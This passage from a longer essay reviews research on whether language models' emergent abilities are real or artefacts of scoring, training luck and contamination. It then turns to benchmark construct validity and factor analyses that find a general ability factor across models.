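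The size at which an ability appears can differ between model families, so a claim that an ability "emerges at 175 billion parameters" applies only to the family in which it was measured. On 14 tasks, a version of PaLM with 62 billion parameters beat chance, while GPT-3 with 175 billion and Google's LaMDA with 137 billion did not. Wei and colleagues suggest better training data as one possible reason.

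### How a scoring rule can produce a jump

The best-known objection comes from Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023). They argue that a model can improve steadily while its score jumps, because of how researchers mark the answers:

1. As models grow, the loss falls smoothly.
2. Since the loss on a token is −log₂ p, the probability p of the correct token rises smoothly.
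3. Many tests give a point only if every token of the answer is right. If the tokens are independent, the model gets a ten-token answer wholly right with probability p¹⁰.
4. The tenth power of p stays small until p is fairly close to 1, and then it climbs steeply.

| Probability that each token is right | Probability that all ten are right | Wrong tokens per answer, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 11% | 2.0 |
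| 0.90 | 35% | 1.0 |
| 0.95 | 60% | 0.5 |
| 0.99 | 90% | 0.1 |

The middle column makes it look as if the model has gained a new ability, but the model has only gone from two mistakes per answer to one mistake in every ten answers. Small tests make the effect worse. When p is 0.5, the model gets about one answer in a thousand completely right, so a 100-question test has a 91 per cent chance of recording a score of zero, which would make the model seem unable to do the task at all.

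The same arithmetic changes the shape of the addition curve. Suppose each answer has three digits and the model gets each digit right independently. Accuracies of 1, 8 and 80 per cent on whole answers then correspond to about 22, 43 and 93 per cent on single digits. Accuracy on whole answers rises by about 6 percentage points per doubling in size between 6 and 13 billion parameters, and by about 19 points per doubling after that. Accuracy on single digits rises by about 19 points per doubling and then by about 13, so it does not speed up. The reported figures are therefore compatible with steady improvement, although this calculation is rough because some sums have four digits, one GPT-3 token can hold several digits, and a mistake in one digit makes others more likely.

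Schaeffer and colleagues tested their explanation on four models from the GPT-3 family, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they required the whole answer to be right, performance on the longer answers jumped as model size increased. They then took the same outputs and counted how many tokens one would have to change, add or delete to correct each answer. By this measure, the models improved smoothly with size. They also made the tests larger and found that even the smallest model got more answers right than chance would predict.

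Schaeffer and colleagues could not run most other models, so they looked at published results on BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks. Over 92 per cent of the cases in a list of emergent abilities that Jason Wei had compiled by hand involved one of two scoring rules. One requires the output to match the correct string exactly, and the other gives a point if the model ranks the right option highest. That figure would be less striking if most of the relevant tasks used those rules anyway. LaMDA provides more direct evidence, because its jumps on several multiple-choice tasks disappeared when they applied a continuous score to the same results.

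Researchers have also created jumps on purpose in small image-recognition networks, which nobody had thought had emergent abilities. These networks get steadily better at classifying handwritten digits as they grow. But if a network scores a point only when it classifies a whole set of digits correctly, the steady improvement appears as a sudden jump in the score.

Wei and colleagues had already considered part of this objection in 2022. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that loss on the correct answers fell as small models grew, even while their scores stayed close to chance. They thought the scoring method did not fully explain the jumps, partly because many occurred on multiple-choice tests, where a model doesn't have to produce a long answer. But multiple-choice scoring also has a cut-off. If the probability a model gives the right option rises from just below that of the most likely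 wrong option to just above it, the score for that question goes from 0 to 1.

Wei later replied that people care about exactly these all-or-nothing scores, as Rogers and Luccioni (2024) report in their position paper *Key Claims in LLM Research Have a Long Tail of Footnotes*. This is a fair point, since an accountant can't use a sum with one wrong digit. Rogers and Luccioni answer that the jump may then be a property of the score rather than of language models in particular. Both can be right. An abrupt rise in usefulness matters to anyone planning for the next model, but it is weak evidence of an abrupt change inside the model, because steady improvement would produce the same curve.

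Schaeffer and colleagues claim less than their title suggests. They say that language models may have emergent abilities, and that their argument covers only some of the abilities previously claimed to be emergent.

### Jumps that smoother scoring does not remove

In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) tested the objection by training more than 30 models on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. The models had between 300 million and 32 billion parameters. They plotted scores on 12 benchmarks against loss instead of model size. Models with the same loss did about equally well, whatever their size.

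On eight of the benchmarks, scores improved steadily from the start. On the other four, models performed at chance level until the loss fell to about 2.2 (about 3.2 bits per token). These four were MMLU (multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects), C-Eval (a similar Chinese test), and the English and Chinese versions of GSM8K (math word problems). For MMLU and C-Eval, Du and colleagues also recorded the probability each model gave the correct option. That measure is continuous, and it showed the same threshold.

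The experiment also used the Brier score, the continuous score that had made LaMDA's jumps disappear. It is the sum of the squared differences between the model's probability for each option and the truth (1 for the right option, 0 for the others), so lower is better. The Brier score improved before the threshold. But with four options, a model with no information about the answer scores 0.75 if it gives each option 25 per cent, and averages 1.5 if it puts all its confidence in a random option. A model can therefore halve its Brier score just by becoming less confident. Before the threshold, the models in the experiment did no better than 0.75. This weakens the evidence from LaMDA, because a steadily improving Brier score does not show that a model was steadily learning the answers.

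Du and colleagues propose to redefine an emergent ability as one that is absent in models with a higher loss and present in models with a lower loss. The new definition is easy to connect to the old one. With a fixed amount of training data, the loss of a model with N parameters is roughly

L(N) = L∞ + (N₀/N)^α

where L∞ is the part of the loss that no increase in size can remove, and N₀ and α are constants. If an ability appears once the loss falls below η, it appears once N exceeds N₀ × (η − L∞)^(−1/α). The loss falls smoothly throughout, but there is still a size below which models lack the ability. The new definition also allows for small models that have trained for longer or on better text. LLaMA-13B, for example, outscored the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on MMLU although its training took less computation.

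These results show a bend in the curve more than a jump, since scores climb gradually after the threshold. The value of 2.2 also depends on the training text and on how developers split it into tokens, so it does not carry over to other families of models. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, attribute sudden gains on MMLU to models learning the multiple-choice format, which may explain part of the bend. It cannot explain all of it, because GSM8K is not multiple-choice, and because models improved from the start on RACE, a reading test with a format much like MMLU's. Du and colleagues think the four tests are simply harder.

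*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports that several continuous measures of a small model, including word length and vocabulary use, changed abruptly at the same point. The objection that a badly chosen measure produced a false jump is harder to sustain when several measures jump at once.

### Luck in training and the problem of prediction

Most scaling graphs show one model at each size, because training a large model is expensive. Zhao and colleagues tested how much performance depends on a model's random initial parameters. They trained hundreds of small networks to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the networks split into two groups, one that added the longer numbers well and one that failed. The two groups remained when the researchers replaced exact-match scoring with a continuous measure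 based on the loss.

The proportion of networks that succeeded rose gradually with size. A graph that plots only one network per size can still show a sudden jump. Suppose that 20 per cent of small networks learn a task, 50 per cent of medium ones and 80 per cent of large ones. A researcher who trains one of each has a 32 per cent chance (0.8 × 0.5 × 0.8) of seeing the small and medium networks fail and the large one succeed. The graph would suggest that only the large network is big enough for the task, although many smaller ones can learn it.

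This result partly supports both earlier positions. The difference between a network that can add long numbers and one that cannot is real, and no change of scoring removes it. But the size at which performance jumps in a single series of models depends partly on chance. Zhao and colleagues also found an abrupt change with size. No network with fewer than three layers learned to add the longer numbers, but some with three layers did, although most networks succeeded only at considerably larger sizes.

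Another of their experiments shows that which rule a network learns can also depend on chance. The networks had to turn statements into questions, such as "My unicorn does move" into "Does my unicorn move?". The training examples fitted both the correct grammatical rule and a cruder rule based on word order. Most of the six-layer networks applied the correct rule to new sentences every time, but some never did, although all had the same design and mixture of training text.

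Zhao and colleagues reset the last part of a 500-million-parameter model in 80 different random ways and trained each version further, because they could not afford to train large models from scratch many times. When a tenth of the new training text came from MMLU, some of the 80 versions learned to give valid multiple-choice answers and the rest scored close to zero. Nearly all the versions of a model three times as large learned the format from the same text. Nobody trains the largest commercial models dozens of times, so we don't know whether they vary in this way.

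*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tracked abilities during training in the Pythia models, which have public copies saved at many stages, using ten training runs at each size. One task was to continue a repeated sequence. The probability that a model gave to the right token stayed very low, then rose sharply between one saved copy and the next. The jump came at different times in different runs, and on average earlier in larger models. It coincided with a change in which earlier tokens the network drew on. Forcing a copy from just before the jump to use the later pattern recovered most of the improvement. Here a sudden gain in performance does reflect a sudden change inside the network, though the ability is very simple.

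Several groups have made progress in predicting when abilities will appear, even if abilities arrive partly by chance. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes two methods. One, PassUntil, measures success rates far too low for an ordinary test to detect, so researchers can extend the trend from small models. The other trains small models directly on a task, which makes the ability appear earlier, and uses that shift to estimate when the ability will appear without direct training. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, predicts when an ability will appear in individual training runs by watching for an internal change that comes before it. In a language designed to fool this method, the change occurred in all ten runs in which the ability could not develop. A stricter rule, which required several internal signs together, gave no false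 alarms. Howe's method works only for abilities whose mechanism researchers already know, and Howe tested it on small models.

Forecasts for particular tasks are still much less reliable than forecasts of the loss, according to *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026). Task forecasts also work better when developers choose the task in advance. Rogers and Luccioni point out that OpenAI predicted GPT-4's performance on one evaluation from models trained with a thousandth of the computation, but the company knew the evaluation beforehand and had designed the training to scale predictably.

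This progress exposes a weakness in the 2022 definition. If an ability counts as emergent only when nobody could have predicted it, a better forecasting method can make it stop being emergent without any change to the model. Unpredictability matters a great deal for safety and planning, but it depends partly on what researchers know.

### Examples in the prompt and familiar training data

Even a real, repeatable jump in performance may not mean that a model has gained the ability the test is named after. Sheng Lu and colleagues argued in 2024 that larger models mainly get better at using the examples in their prompts. They studied 18 models, according to Rogers and Luccioni. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) quotes their conclusion that the supposed abilities come from "a combination of in-context learning, model memory, and linguistic knowledge". Krakauer and colleagues say that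 Lu's group also partly credited instruction tuning, the later training that makes models better at following instructions.

Researchers can check this explanation for a given task by testing models of several sizes before instruction tuning and without examples in the prompt. If the large model still succeeds, examples and tuning cannot account for its success. Failure is harder to interpret, because a model that has the ability may still misinterpret the prompt.

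Lu's explanation reduces the number of emergent abilities, but it does not necessarily count against general intelligence. If one capacity for picking up tasks from examples explains most of the 137 abilities on Wei's list, that capacity is more general than any of them. The case for general intelligence then depends largely on whether the model works out new tasks or only recognises familiar ones, which OpenAI's paper on GPT-3 left open. Rogers and Luccioni cite evidence that networks learn from examples in a prompt only if their training text has a similar structure, which suggests that this capacity itself comes from the training data.

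Another explanation, from Rogers and Luccioni, is that the training data may contain material much like the test. A larger model can store more of this material, so it would do better even without any new ability. A newly written test does not rule this out, because it may still closely resemble something in the training text, and researchers have no good way to search for matches that are not exact.

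They distinguish several meanings of "emergent" in the literature and find most of them unsatisfactory. If an emergent property is one that a model learns in pre-training, the word "learned" is enough. If it is one that the developers did not expect, they have only discovered, at great expense, what is on the web. For example, people have posted many chess games online, so ChatGPT's ability to produce plausible but often illegal chess moves is unsurprising. They take most seriously the definition of an emergent property as one for which the training data contained no evidence at all. They know of no one who has shown that a property meets this standard, and no one can show it for a model whose training data is secret.

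This standard is probably too strict. The web contains many explanations of how to add, and a model that learned addition from them would fail the test, as would a child who learned it at school. A more useful test is whether an ability extends beyond the examples it came from. There are about 8 × 10¹⁹ pairs of ten-digit numbers, millions of times more than the number of tokens in a training collection of several trillion, so a model that reliably adds randomly chosen pairs cannot be recalling memorized answers. There are only 810,000 pairs of three-digit numbers, so recall is more plausible there. For subjects less well defined than arithmetic, researchers would have to remove the relevant text from the training data and retrain models of several sizes, which is feasible only for small models.

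The explanations call for different experiments:

| Explanation of a jump | What researchers can change | Result that counts against it |
|---|---|---|
| All-or-nothing scoring | Give partial credit and use a larger test | The jump remains |
| Luck in training | Train many models at each size | Nearly all fail below one size and succeed above it |
| Better use of examples | Remove the examples and the instruction tuning | The large model still succeeds |
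| Similar training data | Remove similar text and retrain | Large models still succeed and small ones still fail |

A jump that survived all four tests would be good evidence that large models had acquired something small ones lack. Few published curves have been put through even two.

### Emergence in complexity science

Schaeffer told Stanford's institute for human-centred AI that there is no evidence "that the whole is greater than the sum of its parts" in larger models. That phrase expresses an older meaning of emergence, from physics and biology, which has little to do with test scores. Krakauer and colleagues argue that researchers should return to that meaning.

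Krakauer and colleagues use fluid dynamics as their model case. A litre of water contains about 3 × 10²⁵ molecules, and a full description would give the position and momentum of each. An engineer working on a pipe needs only bulk quantities such as pressure and density. These obey their own laws, which the engineer can use without knowing anything about individual molecules. They say that the bulk description "screens off" the molecular one, meaning that the extra detail would hardly improve the prediction. In this sense, a property is emergent when a system has organised itself, suddenly or gradually, so that a much shorter description still predicts its behaviour.

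They list five conditions and say that the word usually applies when at least some of them hold:

1. *Scaling.* Adding more components of the same kind produces a new internal organisation that has a simpler description.
2. *Criticality.* A rapid change, like that of water at its freezing point, produces a new organisation that calls for a new description.
3. *Compression.* The system forms compact internal representations and uses them to work more accurately or efficiently.
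4. *Novel bases.* The system finds a small internal "alphabet" from which it can build up the regularities it has met.
5. *Generalisation.* What the system acquires on one task helps it to do different tasks.

Two networks might both score 80 per cent on addition but get their answers in different ways, so the relevant evidence would be about how a network gets the sum. Suppose researchers found that one network represents each digit and whether to carry a one, and that these few quantities predict its answers, including its mistakes. They could then describe this part of the network as an adder and ignore the millions of parameters involved. If they found that the other network uses thousands of unrelated rules for particular sums, no short description would work.

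Language models are a difficult case for claims of emergence because their structure comes from their inputs. Krakauer and colleagues distinguish "knowledge-out" emergence, in which simple parts following simple rules produce complex structure, from "knowledge-in" emergence, in which a system takes its structure from a complex environment. Quartz produces a voltage when squeezed, although nobody designed or trained its atoms to do so. Training, by contrast, adjusts every parameter of a language model to fit trillions of words, so it is much less surprising that a model trained on grammatical text learns grammar.

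They allow that a trained system can be emergent, and their examples include flocks of birds and the visual cells of animals, which evolution or learning has shaped. But for such systems they want evidence of the internal mechanism as well as the behaviour. A model trained on richer text could match more of the world piece by piece without forming any simpler picture of it.

They also doubt the common comparison between jumps in ability and the freezing of water. Temperature is a single quantity an experimenter can adjust, whereas the "scale" on a graph of language models combines the number of parameters, which interact with one another, with the amount of text, whose contents vary. Two points on such a graph may differ in many ways besides size.

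In 2025, Krakauer and colleagues regarded the evidence of emergent capability in language models as suggestive but incomplete. They mention Othello-GPT, a small network trained on moves in a board game, as a possible case of a compact internal model, but note that others dispute how compact it is. Berti and colleagues have since adopted their standard, asking whether a simple mechanism accompanies an ability, whether altering the mechanism alters the behaviour, and whether one can then ignore the rest of the network. They say researchers have begun to answer these questions for a handful of abilities, but most of the 137 on Wei's list remain untested.

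### Whether intelligence has to be economical

A network with a well-organised adder would have an emergent capability, but Krakauer and colleagues reserve the term "emergent intelligence" for using such compact concepts to solve a broad range of problems quickly and with little effort. They summarise emergence as "more is different" and intelligence as "less is more".

In one example, Krakauer and colleagues compare people with monkeys. Both can learn which arbitrary symbols go together in each of two contexts, and after much trial and error, a similar pattern of activity appears in their brains. A person who is told the rule in a sentence can form that pattern within minutes. Krakauer and colleagues say that nobody has shown the same in a language model. Models do change their behaviour at once when a prompt contains a new instruction, but it is not yet known whether the instruction reorganises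 their internal representations in a comparable way.

Intelligence may not have to be economical. Neither Morris and colleagues' definition nor Legg and Hutter's formula requires it to be. Suppose a machine solved every scientific problem people gave it, including entirely new ones, but used as much electricity as a power station produces and had no elegant ideas. Krakauer and colleagues would call it extraordinarily capable but not intelligent. Many people would call it intelligent and wasteful. No experiment could settle this disagreement, because both sides agree about what the machine does. People who call the machine intelligent see economy as an added condition, which they are free to reject.

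The condition is also vague. A system can be economical with energy, training data, time or the number of concepts it uses, and being economical with one doesn't guarantee being economical with the others. A model might need a huge amount of text to learn physics and then solve problems with a few compact principles. It would do badly on Chollet's measure, which counts experience, but well on a count of concepts. Krakauer and colleagues mention nearly all these kinds of economy without saying how to weigh them or how much is enough, so it is hard to tell whether a model meets their standard.

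They also argue that there is little reason to expect intelligence from language models, because developers have trained them only for capability. This does not follow, because training for capability can produce economical methods if those are the easiest way to get the right answers, as Branwen argued about addition. Determining whether it has done so requires examining the trained networks.

A compact mechanism is more convincing as evidence of intelligence than as part of its definition. If a system handles a thousand kinds of problem with a mechanism far too small to hold a thousand separate methods, it must use some of its parts for many purposes, and it is more likely to handle a new kind of problem. Someone who defines intelligence purely by results could accept this argument, because it gives a reason to expect further results. Finding a large, untidy mechanism would be less decisive,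 since the system might still generalise well, though people would have less reason to rely on it before testing it.

### What a jump implies

Berti and colleagues conclude that an abrupt curve is "neither necessary nor sufficient" for emergence in the complexity-science sense, and this seems right. A jump is unnecessary because a network can reorganise to any extent while its performance curve stays smooth. If a network learned a thousand small skills, each suddenly but at a different time, its average score would rise steadily. Schaeffer and colleagues themselves mention a theory of this kind, by Eric Michaud and others, in which language consists of many discrete skills and larger networks can hold more of them. Smooth curves are therefore grounds for rejecting claims about sudden jumps, but not claims about what has formed inside the network.

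A sudden jump in performance is not enough to show emergence, because many ordinary processes have thresholds. Krakauer and colleagues give the example of a computer program that does nothing useful until a programmer adds the last control loop. Its performance then jumps, but nobody would say that the program had reorganised itself.

In the machine-learning sense, whether emergence requires a jump in performance depends on how one reads Wei and colleagues. Their basic definition requires only that small models lack an ability and large ones have it, which could happen gradually. If one also requires the typical curve, a jump is necessary. Even then, a jump in a score is not enough to show emergence, because the definition is about abilities and the jump may come from how answers are marked or from one lucky run.

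Emergence in either sense is weak evidence of general intelligence, since the abilities on Wei's list could be separate skills and a compact internal adder only does addition. The strongest link between scale and generality probably comes from Du and colleagues, who found that tests of school mathematics and of academic knowledge, in two languages, began to improve at the same loss. One shared capacity might explain that, but the four tests might also happen to be about equally hard. To show a shared capacity, researchers would have to find one mechanism that contributes to several of the tasks, so that disabling it impairs performance on them all and leaves simpler tasks intact.

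General intelligence does not require emergence. Engineers might design it deliberately, or it might grow predictably with scale. Showing that all the famous jumps in performance were artefacts of scoring would therefore refute a claim about how language models acquire their abilities, but it would not settle how general those abilities are.

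## Benchmark batteries and the search for a general factor

To find out how general a model's abilities are, researchers usually give it a battery of tests in different subjects. High scores across the battery seem to show more than skill in one subject. This inference works fairly well for people, because scores on mental tests predict how someone will do at school and at work. For a language model, the inference depends on three assumptions: that the questions are new to the model, that each test measures the ability it is named for, and that the link psychologists found between people's scores and their wider abilities also holds for models.

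Benchmark designers have not always claimed this much. The 2020 paper that introduced MMLU said it measured knowledge acquired in pre-training. MMLU had become no better at measuring intelligence by 2024, but *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests* (Sühr, Dorner and colleagues, 2026) points out that the paper introducing its successor, MMLU-Pro, described MMLU and similar collections as measures of general intelligence.

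### Questions the model has seen before

Memorised answers raise a model's score above its ability. If a model has memorised the answers to a fraction c of the questions and can work out a fraction a of the rest, its score is c + (1 − c)a. A model that can answer 26 per cent of new questions but has memorised half the answers scores 63 per cent.

Fodor (2025), in *Line Goes Up?*, cites a real gap of about this size. On SciEval, a science benchmark, GPT-4 correctly answered 65 per cent of the public physics questions but only 26 per cent of those newly generated by a program. Contamination may not explain the whole gap, since the new questions may also have been harder.

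Models can benefit from familiar kinds of question as well as from familiar answers. Fodor cites an estimate that familiar kinds of question raised the scores of GPT-3-series models by about 20 percentage points on older benchmarks compared with newer ones. Similarly, coaching improves people's scores on parts of an IQ test but makes those scores less predictive of how they will do on other tasks.

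Developers can fit a model to a popular benchmark even if they keep its questions out of the training data. They try many methods and keep those that raise the score, so the methods come to suit that benchmark. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) treats this as a form of contamination too, and recommends keeping some questions secret and generating new ones with a program.

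Contamination could also be mistaken for generality. A developer who collects more web text for training is likely to collect more questions from many benchmarks. The model's scores in law, physics and history would then rise together, even if it had only memorised more answers.

### What 445 benchmarks claim to measure

Bean and colleagues carried out the largest recent review of construct validity. They searched 46,114 papers published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A team of 29 experts then assessed the 445 papers that introduced a new or substantially changed language model benchmark.

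| What the paper does | Share of the 445 | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Defines what the benchmark measures | 78.2% | 348 |
| Offers evidence that the benchmark is valid | 53.4% | 238 |
| Compares models with people | 32.4% | 144 |
| Reports uncertainty or a statistical test | 16.0% | 71 |

The reviewers judged 47.8 per cent of the definitions counted in the first row to be contested, so only about 180 benchmarks, or 41 per cent, had a definition that most researchers would accept. Fewer than one in ten benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.

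GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems, shows how a test's label can be broader than what the test measures. Its designers presented it as a test of informal reasoning, but its word problems also test reading and arithmetic. Bean and colleagues consider it generally valid as a test of school mathematics, but they are less comfortable with treating its scores as evidence of logical reasoning in general.

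The percentages are somewhat uncertain. Most papers had one main reviewer, and when two people reviewed the same 46 papers, their agreement was only moderate (0.52, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance). The review also left out benchmarks that companies released without submitting them to these conferences. A benchmark can still be useful when the definition of what it tests is contested. A score on a "reasoning" test, for example, shows how well a model does the tasks in that test, but treating the score as a measure of reasoning requires further argument.

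### Giving models tests designed for people

Tests designed for people seem to avoid some of these problems, because psychologists and examiners have spent decades checking what they measure. But Sühr and colleagues object that this checking was done on people. A psychological test is calibrated for a particular population, and its scores may mean something else for test-takers outside it.

They write the score on question i as

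Xᵢ = αᵢ + λᵢξ + εᵢ

where ξ is the trait, such as verbal ability, λᵢ is how strongly the answer depends on that trait, αᵢ is the level at which the question starts, and εᵢ is everything else. A test has measurement invariance if two test-takers with the same ξ have the same chances of each answer, whichever group they belong to. A history exam in English lacks it if recent immigrants know the history but misunderstand the questions.

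Personality test scores can mislead because a model can score like an ordinary person while ignoring the questions. Many of these tests ask people to rate statements from 1 to 5 and reverse the scoring for some statements, so that agreeing with "I am quiet" lowers the score for extraversion. If a model answers 4 to everything, it gets 4 on the ordinary statements and 2 on the reversed ones, for an average of 3 if there are equal numbers of each. Human averages lie between about 2.9 and 3.7, so the model would appear to have an ordinary human personality. Exams are less vulnerable to this problem because giving the same answer every time results in a low mark.

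Exam questions may be hard for people and models for different reasons. On GPQA, a benchmark of difficult science questions, human experts did twice as well as non-experts on the easier questions and four times as well on the hardest ones. Fodor reports that models did about equally well on both sets. What made the hardest questions hard for people apparently did not make them hard for those models.

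*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) compared people and models more directly. One test involves finding tokens hidden in boxes without reopening boxes that cannot contain one. The 11 people who took it mainly had trouble remembering where they had looked, but scored about 0.98 out of 1 when they could see their earlier moves. The ten models always had a record of their earlier moves, yet several scored close to zero on the harder picture version. GPT-5's score with pictures rose from 0.63 to 0.99 when the researchers added text that contained no new information.

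The same study compared which versions of the tests were difficult for people and for models. Of the ten models, only GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro resembled people about as closely as people resembled one another. The other eight showed almost no resemblance or the reverse pattern. The study tested few people, and newer models have since overtaken the ten it tested, so the results are limited evidence about models in general, but they show that a total score can hide differences in how people and models fail.

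Sühr and colleagues have a good case against inferring a human trait directly from a model's score. Their case is weaker against definitions of general intelligence based on what a system can do, such as Morris and colleagues'. Under that definition, a bar exam is a sample of legal tasks, and passing it is evidence that a system can do those tasks. But the sample leaves out things that examiners can take for granted in people. A judge in Wyoming sanctioned three lawyers for citing cases that an AI had made up, and few exams would check whether a candidate was likely to make up cases.

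### Fodor's argument and what scores predict

Fodor concludes that benchmark scores are a poor guide to general ability, even when they are high and rising quickly. Developers aim for high scores, which makes the scores less useful as measurements. Researchers also tend to assume that tasks that require intelligence in people also require it in machines, although chess programs showed long ago that this can be false. Few benchmark designers have checked whether high scores correlate with good performance on work that people need done. In interviews with 19 people who had used benchmarks to make decisions about models, most doubted that the scores were relevant to real tasks.

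Fodor's most instructive example is an experiment in which researchers trained BERT, an earlier language model, on logic problems generated by a program. BERT solved new problems from the same program almost perfectly. When a second program drew problems from the same set of possibilities in a slightly different way, BERT's accuracy fell sharply, almost to chance on the harder ones. BERT had learned statistical quirks of the first program's output, so testing it on more problems from that program would have produced a more precise but still misleading score.

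This shows what can happen, but not how often it happens in much larger models. Fodor also argued in February 2025 that reasoning models still relied on superficial rules of thumb and did not learn the structure of problems. Models have since found proofs for open problems, which is hard to reconcile with such a broad claim. He is still right on the narrower point that a higher score on a well-known test need not mean an equally large improvement elsewhere.

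Defenders of benchmarks can reply that scores predict something beyond the test. Sühr and colleagues acknowledge that when researchers rebuilt well-known image-recognition test sets from scratch, the models' accuracy changed but their ranking stayed much the same. They add that such rankings are reliable only among models trained on the same data, and competing commercial models are trained on different data.

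Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, used language models' scores on 18 tasks to predict their scores on a nineteenth, and repeated this for each of the 19 tasks. He fitted the relationship on the lower-scoring 80 per cent of models and tested it on the top 20 per cent. The average squared error was about a third of that from predictions based on model size alone, so scores on some tasks do help predict scores on others.

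Models' test scores predict their other test scores better than they predict usefulness at work. But over several years, scores have risen along with the length and difficulty of the software projects models can finish, which would be surprising if scores measured only skill at taking tests. This rough association supports using scores to tell a much better model from a much worse one, but it helps little in comparing two current models whose scores differ by a few points.

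### How to extract a general factor

Some scores predict others, so a single ability may lie behind them all. The psychologist Charles Spearman proposed this about people in 1904, after noticing that those who did well on one mental test tended to do well on the rest. Psychologists call this pattern of positive correlations a positive manifold, and they call the single dimension that summarises it the general factor, or g.

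Researchers apply the same method to models by making a table with a row for each model and a column for each test. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) treats the models as respondents and the tasks as test items, and describes the analogy with psychology as mathematical rather than cognitive. After putting each column on a common scale, with an average of 0 and a variance of 1, the researchers calculate the correlation between every pair of tests. The simplest factor model then writes a score as

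zᵢ = λᵢg + eᵢ

where g is the model's position on the general factor, λᵢ is the loading of test i on it, and eᵢ is whatever is specific to that test. If the tests have nothing else in common, the correlation between tests i and j is λᵢλⱼ.

Suppose three tests correlate at 0.72 for mathematics and reading, 0.63 for mathematics and coding, and 0.56 for reading and coding. A single factor with loadings of 0.9 for mathematics, 0.8 for reading and 0.7 for coding reproduces all three correlations exactly. The factor's share of the variance is the average squared loading, (0.81 + 0.64 + 0.49) ÷ 3, or about 65 per cent.

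A related method, principal component analysis, finds the weighted total of the scores that captures as much variance as possible. It does not separate out the variance specific to each test, so it gives a higher figure. For the same three correlations, the first component accounts for about 76 per cent of the variance. Percentages from the two methods are not directly comparable.

### Ilić and Gignac's study

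In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, Ilić and Gignac (2024) started with 3,862 models from Hugging Face. Many were near copies of one another, so they cut the sample to 591. They chose 12 tests to cover reasoning, mathematics, reading and specialised knowledge.

All the correlations were positive and averaged 0.73, compared with about 0.45 to 0.50 in people. A general factor accounted for 65.6 per cent of the variance, compared with 40 to 50 per cent in people. The researchers had expected four narrower factors beneath it but found only one, which combined reading and knowledge. Scores on the general factor correlated 0.54 with the number of parameters, rising steeply up to about 10 billion parameters and more slowly after that.

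The factor may be so strong partly because the tests were similar. Nine of the 12 used questions from MMLU, and three of those nine used its elementary mathematics questions. None tested spatial ability. Ilić and Gignac acknowledge that the narrow range of tests may have inflated the factor, and this is one reason they call it "artificial general ability" rather than artificial general intelligence.

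Ilić and Gignac also leave open whether the factor reflects intelligence or achievement. In their terms, intelligence is demonstrated on new problems, and achievement is expertise acquired through training. A student who has studied every subject and one who learns unusually fast may get the same exam results. Telling them apart requires unfamiliar problems or a record of how much each has studied, and the researchers had neither for the models.

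### Newer attempts to put models on one scale

Later studies have found a strong first factor in other collections of models and tests. David Krakauer, a co-author of *Large Language Models and Emergence*, goes further in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) and places each model on a single scale from 0 to 100.

| Study | Models | Tests | Share of variance for the first factor |
|---|---|---|---|
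| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 | 72% of the variance that the factors explain |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% (principal components) |

On Krakauer's scale, Llama 2 70B Chat scores 0, GPT-4 scores 58, and o1-preview and DeepSeek R1 both score about 100. The end points are the weakest and strongest models in the sample, so 100 does not represent human ability or any other fixed level.

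Newer models tend to be better at everything, and this alone could produce a general factor. Krakauer therefore calculated how far each model was above or below the trend for its release date. With the trend removed, the first component's share of the variance fell from 90 to 77 per cent. Progress over time apparently accounts for some of the factor, but even among models released at about the same time, those that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on the others.

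Krakauer also argues that the general factor peaked in 2023 and early 2024, then weakened as models began to specialise. The first component's share fell from 92 per cent in that period to 64 per cent after September 2024, but the later figure comes from only four models, which he concedes are too few to confirm the change. Correlations can also fall without specialisation, because scores near the top of a test vary less.

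His evidence of specialised abilities beneath the general factor is weak for another reason. After he removed the first component, the average correlation between the five tests was −0.24, which he interprets as evidence of trade-offs that had been masked by the general factor. But the tests had nearly equal weights in that component, so what remains of each model's scores must add up to roughly zero. With five tests that vary about equally, this alone makes the average correlation about −0.25. The remaining positive correlations, such as 0.59 between hard mathematics and hard science, are more interesting, though they too come from only 19 models.

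Kearns suspects that the general factor is mostly a stand-in for model size. When he controlled for the number of parameters and allowed scores to level off at the top and bottom, two large factors, accounting for 41 and 36 per cent of the shared variance, replaced the dominant one. He calls the original factor illusory. However, a version of his analysis that allowed for the levelling off but did not control for size gave almost the same result (41 and 37 per cent), so controlling for size cannot have split the factor. Removing the effect of size lowered the average correlation between tasks only from 0.64 to 0.48, about the level found in people.

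### Why the factor need not be an ability inside a model

The computation used in training depends on the amount of text as well as the number of parameters. Training a model of the same size on ten times as much text takes roughly ten times as much computation. Sühr and colleagues suggest that benchmark scores may be correlated because they all reflect this computation, which may or may not be the same thing as intelligence.

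Suppose two tests, one of poetry and one of chemistry, each correlate 0.9 with training compute and share nothing else. On a common scale, their scores are

poetry = 0.9C + e₁ and chemistry = 0.9C + e₂

where C is compute and e₁ and e₂ are unrelated to it and to each other. The correlation between the tests is then 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. Among models trained with the same amount of compute, it is zero. Ten tests like these would produce a general factor that accounts for 81 per cent of the variance, more than Ilić and Gignac found, even if each model used entirely separate machinery for each test.

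Larger cities tend to have more dentists and more cinemas, so a factor analysis of such counts would also yield a general factor, even though no single mechanism inside a city provides both dental care and films. The factor describes how cities differ from one another, and a general factor for language models likewise describes differences between models. A group of models that all had full marks on every test would show no general factor, however general their abilities were.

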